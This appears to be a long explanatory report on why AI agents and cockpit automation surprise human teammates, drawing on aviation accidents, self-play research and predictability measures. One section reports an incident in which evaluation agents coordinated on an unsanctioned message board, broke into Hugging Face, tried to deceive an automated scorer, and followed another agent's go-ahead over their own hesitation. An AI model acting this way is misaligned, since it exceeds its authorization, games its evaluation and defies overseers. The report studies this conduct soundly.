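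Across all these tasks, the random share of the error grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and each repair task into those longer and shorter than the median for that item. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes the incoherence, because a run may be long as a result of going wrong early.

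Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

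Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens, but they point out that variance usually accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. One way to correct it is averaging. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A drone searching a stairwell can't do this because it can't fly the same search many times and average the results.

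*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)* objects that the incoherence measure would rate a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever erred, and a rock as very coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the Hot Mess researchers, replied that having such a model would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments as a guide to future systems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion drawn from them.

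Much of this dispute is about whether very capable AI would pursue a wrong goal consistently. For a human teammate, the criticism about proportions is clearly right, because the total amount of variance matters more than its share of the error. A model that errs once in a thousand attempts, always at random, is easier to work with than one that is wrong half the time in a mixture of ways. The measure is also based mainly on results. Two software repairs that pass the same tests count as identical even if they changed different files, so a system could appear perfectly consistent while solving the task differently every time. All the models tested date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

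### The Hugging Face incident

When agents can affect one another, each agent's actions depend on what the others have done, so designers learn little about the group by testing one agent alone. In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and intended each to work alone. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

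METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood Research researcher, found that one agent had set up the main unsanctioned message board and that roughly 1,200 agents used it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not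 check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. A developer who knew this might reasonably have expected them to stop once they had the answers. To predict the attack, the developer would also have had to know that the agents expected a check.

The group also did things that its members' individual tasks would not suggest. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it, but others refused. An agent's next action could also depend on what another agent was about to write, which made it harder to predict. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the action seemed unauthorized, then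 continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

The developers had some warning. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on an earlier message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Part of the surprise therefore came from a loss of common ground among people, because one team had information that another needed.

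METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so they didn't independently check OpenAI's explanation that it generalized from multi-agent training. The incident also involved unusual conditions, including impossible tasks and agents assigned to break into software, so it doesn't show that a group of search drones would behave this way. It does show that a design meant to keep agents apart is a weak basis for predicting each agent's behaviour separately.

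### Can anyone predict a more capable system?

Better objectives, more varied training and closer monitoring might have prevented many of these surprises, but some researchers argue that designers cannot prevent one kind.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind to play the board game Go, faced Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone so far from the edge of the board that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) illustrates this kind of unpredictability with AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and the chess computer Deep Blue. Their developers knew that the program would try to win, but not which move it would choose on each turn.

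Yampolskiy claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than any person, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the premise that the system is more intelligent than anyone. By the same reasoning, a spectator at the Seoul match who could predict every one of AlphaGo's moves could have beaten Lee by playing them.

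The proof rules out predicting every decision, but a person might still predict most of them. A beginner at chess can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible. The proof also assumes that the person has no aid. Someone with a copy of a deterministic program and the same inputs could run it in advance to see its next move, without being good at Go. A firefighter on the stairs, however, has no time to do this.

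A system does not have to be more intelligent than its observers to surprise them. Yampolskiy quotes a passage about AI that is less competent than people overall but searches options that people find hard to handle. Sims's toppling creatures, for example, had only simple neural networks.

Even so, the tradeoff in this argument is real for a rescue team. If the drone can plan a search better than the officer can, it must sometimes make turns that she would not have chosen. She could make it predictable by requiring it to fly the route she would have taken, but she would lose the advantage of its planning.

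The usual reply to arguments that AI is unpredictable is that people can foresee its outcomes even when they can't foresee its moves. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". As a program becomes more capable, an observer should be less confident about its exact actions and more confident that it will achieve its goal. A spectator at AlphaGo's match in Seoul could have sensibly bet on it to win without being able to predict move 37. Similarly, in physics, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes are predictable at a coarser level even though nobody can calculate their details by a shortcut.

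Predicting the outcome is enough only if people know the system's goal and the outcome covers everything they care about. Go meets both conditions, because the rules define winning and no move can hurt anyone. Sims could have correctly predicted that his creatures would reach high speeds and still wrongly expected them to walk. OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would keep trying to pass the evaluation, but that prediction would not have included a break-in at another company. Yampolskiy observes that there are many paths to any goal, most of which have undesirable side effects.

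### Forecasting success instead of moves

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* relies on the same reply when it proposes forecasting validity indicators, such as success or safety, instead of behaviour. The forecast can come from a person, from the system's own confidence estimate, or from an "assessor", a separate model trained on records of where the system succeeded and failed. An assessor doesn't require information about how the system works.

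One of the paper's examples uses agents from the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition that includes navigation tasks. Researchers tried to predict whether each agent would succeed at each task. Forecasts based on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every attempt a 50% chance of success. Using each agent's own success rate improved the score to 0.176. A model that used the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position reached 0.154.

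In another example, an assessor estimated the chance that GPT-3, an early large language model, would succeed on each item of a data-reformatting task before it ran. The researchers discarded items with a chance below 1 per cent, which avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2 per cent of all items to 69.2 per cent of those kept. People may predict failures less well than the available information allows. Their ratings of a question's difficulty predict well where language models will fail, but the paper cites research in which people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot the errors themselves.

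An assessor would help an officer decide whether to send a drone upstairs. If it gave the drone a 95 per cent chance of searching the third floor safely, she could send it. If it gave 40 per cent, she could send a person or wait for the smoke to clear. But a firefighter on the stairs would learn almost nothing from either number about where the drone would turn next.

People can also predict what a system will do without being able to predict whether it will succeed. The paper gives the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to everything. Anyone can predict its next output, but predicting when that output will be wrong means solving the original classification problem. Likewise, a drone that turned left at every junction would be easy to avoid, but the officer would have no better idea of whether it would find the survivors.

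The method could come closer to what the firefighter needs. Its definitions allow any measurable indicator and a very short forecasting horizon, so designers could train an assessor to estimate whether the drone will stay out of the stairwell for the next ten seconds. She could use that forecast without knowing the drone's exact path. But the designers would need records of many flights near people to train the assessor, and the forecast would have to reach her in time for her to act. The forecast would also be least reliable in a building unlike any in those records, because an assessor trained on past flights can fail in new conditions, just as the drone can.

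## Why do systems that work as designed still surprise their teammates?

People who work with a drone usually have only a display, a short course and their memory of what it did last time, while its designers can study its code and thousands of test flights. Airline pilots have been in the same position with cockpit automation since the 1980s, and research on them provides some of the best evidence of how a system can follow its design exactly and still surprise a trained partner.

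### Modes in the cockpit

The flight management system is a computer that can fly an airliner along a route the pilots enter. It has many modes, which are settings that determine its target and the controls it uses to reach it. In vertical speed mode, for example, it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent, while in level change mode it holds a chosen airspeed and lets the rate vary. To predict what the aircraft will do next, a pilot has to know which mode is active and what would end it.

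Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that a typical transport aircraft has about 25 of these modes (quoted in AeroSafety World, 2008). They found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan.

Some mode changes follow directly from a button press. Others happen when the aircraft reaches a target, or when the system acts to keep it within safe limits. If a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for too steep a climb, the airspeed falls and the system automatically switches to level change mode, which can alter the rate of climb dramatically.

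Mode changes are hardest to foresee when they are a side effect of an input meant for another purpose. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an Airbus A320 crash at Bangalore in 1990 that killed 92 people. During the approach, a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, this input also put it into a mode called "open descent". In that mode, the engines idle and the system maintains airspeed by lowering the nose, ignoring any programmed altitude limits. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but the idling engines could not recover in time.

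The display had shown the new mode, but Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot missed it because he had no reason to expect a change. Other displays are ambiguous even to someone looking at them. On one aircraft of that period, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. The two settings produce very different descents.

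### What Sarter and Woods found

Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them, and 135 replied. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation. In 25 of these, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to follow it. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded.

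In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level, and its airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190. The pilots eventually worked out why and started the descent themselves. The computer then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

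Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots and found that the aircraft still surprised about 55 per cent of those with more than a year's experience on it. He summarized pilots' most common questions about automated cockpits as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The last question is about predictability, and a pilot who can't answer the first two will struggle to answer it.

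Pilots can report only the surprises they remember in a survey, so Sarter and Woods also tested 20 pilots in a training simulator, on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Most of the 20 managed routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty.

The pilots had far more trouble with rare situations. The researchers asked them how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the throttles, reversing the engines and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would have pushed the throttles forward again. Of the four who said they would disconnect it, one thought this was simply standard procedure. Later the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway, which made its indicator disappear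 from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display.

Five of the six trainees, but only two of the fourteen experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to reach it. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots who do this are communicating with the system as they would with a colleague, who would take a new altitude as an instruction to fly there.

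The study has limits because its pilots volunteered, those with a story to tell may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the simulator pilots had to answer questions while flying. But the survey, the simulator test and observations of pilots in training all revealed similar gaps. Sarter and Woods attribute them to weak feedback about what the system is doing and to incomplete mental models of how its modes interact. They also use Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for systems that help most when there is little to do and demand most attention when people are busiest. Mode changes are most frequent during climb and descent, when pilots have the least time to think about them.

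### Do pilots trust the automation too much?

Surprises remained common a generation later. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, who each experienced about three surprises a year. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one case caused damage. This fits Christoffersen and Woods's argument that many such systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful in dealing with uncommunicative machines.

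The survey answers favoured the explanation that pilots pay attention but don't know enough about the system to make sense of what they see. The survey compared this with another explanation, that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. If that were so, a surprise should greatly reduce their trust, and an alarm or a colleague should often alert them to the problem. But after their latest surprise, 59 per cent of pilots reported no change in trust, and 89 per cent said they had noticed the problem themselves. Only 12 per cent listed excessive trust or complacency among the causes.

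This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because pilots can't report surprises they never noticed and few people are likely to call themselves complacent. The most common cause they gave was a system malfunction, in 63 per cent of cases. The study interprets these answers as a sign of poor understanding of the system, mainly on the grounds that aircraft systems are so reliable, but it did not check the pilots' accounts against maintenance records.

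### Hidden compensation

Automation can also surprise people by correcting a problem so smoothly that they don't know it exists. Suppose ice builds up faster on an airliner's left wing than on its right:

1. The left wing loses some lift and starts to drop.
2. The autopilot moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, just enough to level the wings.
3. More ice forms, and the autopilot adds more correction. The instruments still show a level aircraft, and the pilots, whose hands are off the controls, don't feel the growing effort.
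4. The autopilot reaches the limit of the correction it can apply and disconnects.
5. The correction disappears, and the aircraft rolls sharply to the left. The pilots have to recover an aircraft that they did not know was in trouble.

A crash in Michigan in January 1997 followed a similar sequence. A Comair Embraer 120 gathered ice while flying on autopilot. The autopilot disconnected as the aircraft banked past 45 degrees, and it rolled over and crashed, killing all 29 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the extra force needed on the control wheel and acted on it.

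A rescue crew would face the same problem with a drone holding its position in a strong draught. The drone could hover steadily until its motors reached full power, and then the air would carry it across the landing. A firefighter could predict this if she could see how much power the motors were using, but she couldn't tell that from watching the drone hover.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In principle, pilots could have learned about the modes that surprised them from training and manuals. But the flight crew manuals for the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, did not explain a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger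 engines changed how it handled in that condition. The system relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor giving falsely high readings. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with a switch on his control wheel. About five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The software had worked as designed, but on false sensor data. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and regained control by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail, without knowing that MCAS existed. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing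 factor.

Boeing then told airlines about the system and referred pilots to the existing procedure for cutting the power. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar sensor failure and cut the power, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. After they restored power, MCAS acted again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Telling crews about a behaviour makes it easier to predict, but they also need a way to stop it that works in the time and conditions they have.

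### Adaptation to a partner

Crews learn much of what they know about a machine by watching it, and this works only while the machine keeps behaving the same way. Klein and colleagues argued in 2004 that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable. If a system keeps adapting to its operator's working style, the operator may become reluctant to adapt to it because the changes are confusing.

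Suppose a drone learns that a firefighter usually starts with the rooms on the left, so it begins taking those on the right. Meanwhile, she has noticed that the drone usually goes left, so she starts on the right too. They meet in the same doorway because each has adjusted to a habit the other has just dropped.

This is an argument by Klein and colleagues, not an experimental result, and people do adapt to one another successfully. Students in the cursor experiment by Vesper and colleagues did so when they could see each other. Adaptation is therefore probably safer when the partner can see it happening.

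### Updates that break expectations

A software update can invalidate what a team has learned over months. When Sarter and Woods did their survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Each required a different format and procedure for entering some altitude restrictions. Pilots sent in 54 reports of data-entry problems, many due to these differences. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format, and in some cases the delay in finding it contributed to an aircraft violating its altitude limits.

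An update can make an AI more accurate and still surprise its teammates by changing where it makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. People inspected objects on a simulated assembly line and decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation about each one. Feedback let them learn which kinds of object the AI got wrong, so they could overrule it on those. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate version. If the new version made mistakes on objects that the old one had judged correctly, people continued to accept its advice about them, and the team could perform worse than before.

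Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as follows:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the new one in 85. If all 15 of the new version's errors are among the old version's 20, compatibility is 80/80, or 1. Users can keep overruling the AI in the same 20 cases, though five of those overrides will be unnecessary. If all 15 errors are in cases the old version got right, compatibility falls to 65/80, or about 0.81. The new version is just as accurate as in the first example, but users will now trust it in all 15 cases it gets wrong.

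The researchers also tested AI models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Ordinary training did not produce compatible updates for any of these tasks. They then added a penalty during training for errors that the old version had not made. This made updates more compatible while keeping them accurate, although raising the penalty to gain more compatibility usually reduces accuracy somewhat. But accepting or rejecting a recommendation is much simpler than sharing a stairwell with a drone. An update can change the drone's speed, timing and route even if it still finds the same survivors.

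Software agents can now change in more ways than these models could. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer may update an agent's underlying model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it new tools. The agent's memory of earlier conversations may also change which information it uses. People may therefore return to what appears to be the same agent and get different decisions from it, sometimes without knowing it has changed. Lou and colleagues call this "regime uncertainty" and distinguish it from uncertainty about what an agent will do next within a single task. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often such changes disrupt real teams.

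A project can also change while the agent stays the same. For *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied a scientific team and a machine-learning research team at work, along with their own experience of working with agents. They observe that plans and specifications can remain in a shared repository after their significance to the work has changed. An agent may follow such a plan exactly and still surprise colleagues who have moved on. The same thing happened to the 737 crew who left the old cruising altitude in their computer. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which teams build a shared understanding, act on it, drift apart and have to rebuild it. They present their cases as illustrations and have not yet tested the framework.

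### Private conventions from self-play

Some agents are hard for people to predict from the first meeting because they have only worked with copies of themselves. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and lose all their points if they make three wrong plays. A player can use a turn to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number, but hints are limited, so good players convey more than the literal hint. If someone points out a single red card, the partner may infer that it is safe to play, since there would be little other reason to mention it.

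Agents trained by self-play also developed hidden meanings, but theirs were often arbitrary. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that it could probably discard its fourth card, while another used them to indicate which card to play. Either convention works if both players know it, but a partner who mistakes one for the other may discard a valuable card.

Bard and colleagues tested eleven agents in every pairing for 1,000 games. Ten had trained separately with the same method, and one had trained with another. In the two-player game, each agent averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored essentially zero with every unfamiliar partner. The rules make this failure look especially severe, because a pair loses all its points after a third mistake. The agents also could not learn from a new partner's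 play.

Separate training doesn't always produce different conventions. Agents trained with the second method developed nearly identical strategies in each run, perhaps partly because their limited memory of the game left fewer strategies available.

Self-play works better in competitive games such as chess than in cooperative ones. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees an agent a minimum result against any opponent. There is no such guarantee in a cooperative game, because the value of a move depends on how the partner responds.

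Systems trained only with copies of themselves can also coordinate poorly with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Self-play agents, which trained with copies of themselves, did very well with those copies but much worse with human partners. The researchers then recorded people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that model as its partner. This agent generally did better with real people than the self-play agents, although its advantage varied between kitchens. The self-play agents had learned to cook efficiently, but they had never needed to allow for a partner who hesitated or took a different route.

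Researchers have since developed training methods that improve scores with unfamiliar partners in both games, though people don't always like working with the Hanabi agents that score well. Agents built on language models also start with an advantage because they pick up many human conventions from the writing they learn from. But they may not check that a partner has understood them. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others in which language models clarified and acknowledged less often than people did, and seemed to assume common ground. A drone that understood ordinary English could still misinterpret an officer's order to search "the back room" and fly off without asking which room she meant.

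## How is predictability measured?

To measure how predictable a drone is to a firefighter, a researcher ideally needs to record both what the firefighter expected the drone to do and what it did. Prediction tests provide both. Researchers can also ask people how predictable a machine seemed, or infer their expectations from how they act and how regularly the team communicates. Some measures use only the machine's actions. The choice of measure matters because two measures can rank the same machines in opposite orders.

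### Asking people what will happen next

In a prediction test, the researcher shows people a situation, such as a drone approaching a blocked corridor, and asks what the drone will do. If people choose a single answer, the score is the share they get right. If they give a probability for each possible action, the researcher can use the Brier score or surprisal. Both improve when people give a high probability to what actually happens.

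In a simulation, researchers can test prediction during the task by stopping the action without warning, blanking the screens and questioning the participants before restarting. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Participants answer questions about what is around them, what it means and what will happen next, and the researchers check the answers against the simulator's record. Only the questions about the future test prediction, because an officer may know where a drone is without knowing where it is going.

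A high prediction score can mislead if one action is much more common than the rest. Suppose a drone flies past nine doorways out of ten and turns back at the tenth. A firefighter who always predicts it will fly on is right 90 per cent of the time, but she misses every turn that could bring the drone back towards her. Researchers therefore need to compare people's scores with the score they would get by always guessing the most common action, or test rare situations separately, as Sarter and Woods did when they asked pilots about abandoning a take-off.

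Pausing to ask questions also changes the task. People who expect questions may watch the drone more closely than they would in a real fire, and a list of possible answers may suggest an action they would not have considered. Someone who answers correctly after twenty seconds of thought might have only two seconds in a real fire. Spoken answers can also miss some of what people know. For example, two people carrying a stretcher may adjust to each other's steps without being able to describe the next one.

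Prediction tests are only one way to find out what people believe about a machine. In *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2027 workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list many others, including interviews, drawings, card sorting and asking people to teach someone else how the system works. They argue that results are hard to compare because each method makes different assumptions about what a mental model is. They give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read certain files, and so exposes sensitive data to an outside company. A prediction test would reveal that mistake only if the researcher had thought to ask about those files.

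### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

Forecasts given as probabilities let a researcher separate two reasons why people fail to predict a machine: it may act randomly, or they may have the wrong expectations. Let p(a) be the probability that a drone takes action a in a particular situation, and q(a) the probability that the crew gives to that action. The surprisal of an action depends only on the crew's expectation:

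surprisal of a = −log₂ q(a)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. An action that the crew gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, the same as the result of a fair coin toss. Each halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

Entropy measures how random the drone's own behaviour is. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every possible action:

entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

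Cross-entropy is the crew's average surprisal over many encounters with the same situation. The drone's real behaviour determines how often each action occurs, and the crew's expectation determines how surprising it is:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ q(a)

Cross-entropy can be split into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy + gap

gap = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) ÷ q(a)]

Statisticians call the gap the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the crew's probabilities match the drone's real ones, and positive otherwise.

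Two imaginary drones illustrate the difference. Drone A always climbs when it meets a blocked corridor, but the crew gives climbing a probability of only 0.1. Drone B is equally likely to wait or turn left, and the crew gives each action a probability of 0.5.

| | Drone A, first meeting | Drone A, once the crew gives climbing 0.9 | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
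| Gap | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 0 bits |
| Average surprisal | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 1 bit |

Drone A is deterministic in this situation, yet at first it surprises the crew more than three times as much as drone B, which acts randomly. Once experience teaches the crew to expect drone A to climb, their surprisal falls to 0.15 bits. More experience cannot lower their average surprisal with drone B.

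A crew can also have the wrong expectations about a random machine. If they expected drone B to wait 90 per cent of the time but it waited only half the time, the surprisal would be 0.15 bits when it waited and 3.32 bits when it didn't. The average would be 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the drone's randomness and 0.74 from the crew's mistake, the only part that training could remove.

These numbers depend on the researcher's choices. Dividing "climb" into "climb slowly" and "climb fast" can raise the entropy without any change in the drone. Combining situations can also raise it. A drone that always climbs at blocked corridors and always turns left at open doors has zero entropy in each situation, but a researcher who combined equal numbers of both would calculate 1 bit. If a crew member gives an action zero probability and it happens, the surprisal is infinite, so researchers usually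 set a small minimum probability.

Surprisal also doesn't measure harm. A drone that unexpectedly blinks a light may get the same score as one that unexpectedly drops into the stairwell. An average over the whole crew can hide a dangerous disagreement, such as when several people expect the drone to climb and one is about to walk underneath it.

### Measures that use only the machine's actions

Asking a crew for probabilities takes time, so researchers would like to estimate how a machine will seem to people before anyone works with it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) calculates several measures for this purpose for programs that play Hanabi, the cooperative card game in which self-play agents developed private conventions. The team ran 125 two-player games for each pairing of agents. They wanted measures that could eventually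 guide an agent's training, which usually takes far too many games for people to judge each one.

One measure was the entropy of an agent's actions, which is high when the agent spreads its moves evenly over the available types. Another was action-response entropy, which covers actions together with the responses to them. A third was the number of moves that make no sense whatever the partner does, such as discarding a card the agent knows it could play.

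The study included an agent that chose legal moves at random, as an extreme case for comparison. Among the eight agents later chosen for games with people, it had the highest action entropy (2.91), as expected, but also the lowest action-response entropy (4.11, compared with 4.73 for the strongest self-play agent). If low action-response entropy indicated predictability, the random agent would be the most predictable of the eight.

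Siu and colleagues think this happened because the random agent lost its games very early and so encountered fewer situations. The same problem affected one of their counts of senseless moves. The random agent rarely played a card it knew was unplayable, probably because its games seldom lasted long enough for it to find out. A drone that kept crashing in the first corridor could look very regular for the same reason. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing agents in the same situations.

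Even a fair comparison of entropy would leave out the person working with the machine. Drone A has lower entropy than drone B from the start, yet it surprises a new crew far more. Entropy is therefore more useful as a lower limit on how much a machine will surprise people than as an estimate of how much it will. Siu and colleagues tested a separate question, whether people prefer agents with low entropy, with 241 participants.

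### Predictable and legible movement

Another approach replaces the person with a mathematical model of what an observer would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, did this for robots that reach for objects beside people. They defined predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

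An observer judges predictability by starting with the goal and imagining the movement, but judges legibility by starting with the movement and working out the goal. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare legibility to the neat handwriting people use for others, and predictability to the usual scrawl a friend would expect to find in their diary.

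Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot hand is about to pick up the one on the right. An observer who knows this will most expect a straight reach, but to an observer who doesn't, the start of that reach could lead to either cup. The robot can reveal its goal sooner by swinging its hand out to the right and then curving back to the cup. This makes the movement more legible but less predictable, because nobody who knew the goal would expect the detour.

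Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer as someone who expects the robot to be efficient. They assign each path a cost, such as its length, and score it as follows:

predictability = exp(−cost)

The score falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost rises. To model how the observer infers the goal, they use Bayes' rule. A goal becomes more probable if the movement so far would be an efficient way to start towards it, and less probable if it would be a strange way to start. The legibility score, as given in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

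legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments, so a movement scores well if it reveals the goal near the start. The integrals can be replaced by sums over a few moments to make an example, here with invented numbers:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of the right-hand cup, straight reach | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
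| Probability of the right-hand cup, curved reach | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The curved reach is more legible than the straight one, with a score of 0.77 against 0.56, but it is less predictable. If the straight reach is 1 unit long and the curved one 1.3, their predictability scores are 0.37 and 0.27.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability as the average log probability of each step a robot takes, given its goal and surroundings. This is average surprisal with the sign reversed. According to the paper, a robot can make its goal obvious and still move unpredictably, for example by jittering or abruptly changing its route.

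A firefighter on the stairs seldom knows a drone's goal, so a high predictability score in this sense may be of little use to her. She has to work out which floor the drone is heading for before she can predict its path. Legible movement may make the drone more predictable to her, in the everyday sense, than the straightest path would.

All of these scores depend on the model of the observer. If the researcher assumes that people expect the shortest path, but a crew expects the drone to keep away from walls, the score doesn't reflect how predictable the drone is to that crew. Dragan and Srinivasa call finding the right cost function for each observer a key challenge. In Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), *Generating Legible Motion*, moderately exaggerated movements made the goal clearer to novice observers, but beyond a certain point, people became confused and less confident about what the robot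 intended. A robot that maximizes its legibility score without a limit on exaggeration can therefore become harder to understand.

### Distance from the expected plan

A drone can fly down every corridor as expected and still visit the floors in an order that puzzles the officer. Researchers who study robot planning use the term "explicability" for how closely a robot's plan matches the one a person would expect. They score it by measuring the distance between the two plans, with zero meaning that the robot plans to do exactly what the person expects.

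Suppose the officer expects the drone to search the second, third and fourth floors in that order and then return, but the drone plans to start on the fourth floor and work down before returning. If the researcher compares only which actions each plan contains, the distance is zero, because both plans contain the same four actions. If the researcher compares the plans position by position, two of the four actions differ. The position-by-position measure is better for an officer who wants to send people to the fourth floor first. The simpler measure may be enough for a commander who only needs to know that the drone will cover the building.

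To calculate the distance, a researcher has to know what plan the person expects. People can write down their plans before the mission, or the researcher can build a model from plans that people have previously judged sensible. There may be more than one acceptable plan. An officer who has no preference between searching upwards and downwards would not find either order strange, so the researcher should compare the drone's plan with the closest one she would accept. But even if the drone's plan is fully explicable, she may not be able to predict which order it will choose before it starts.

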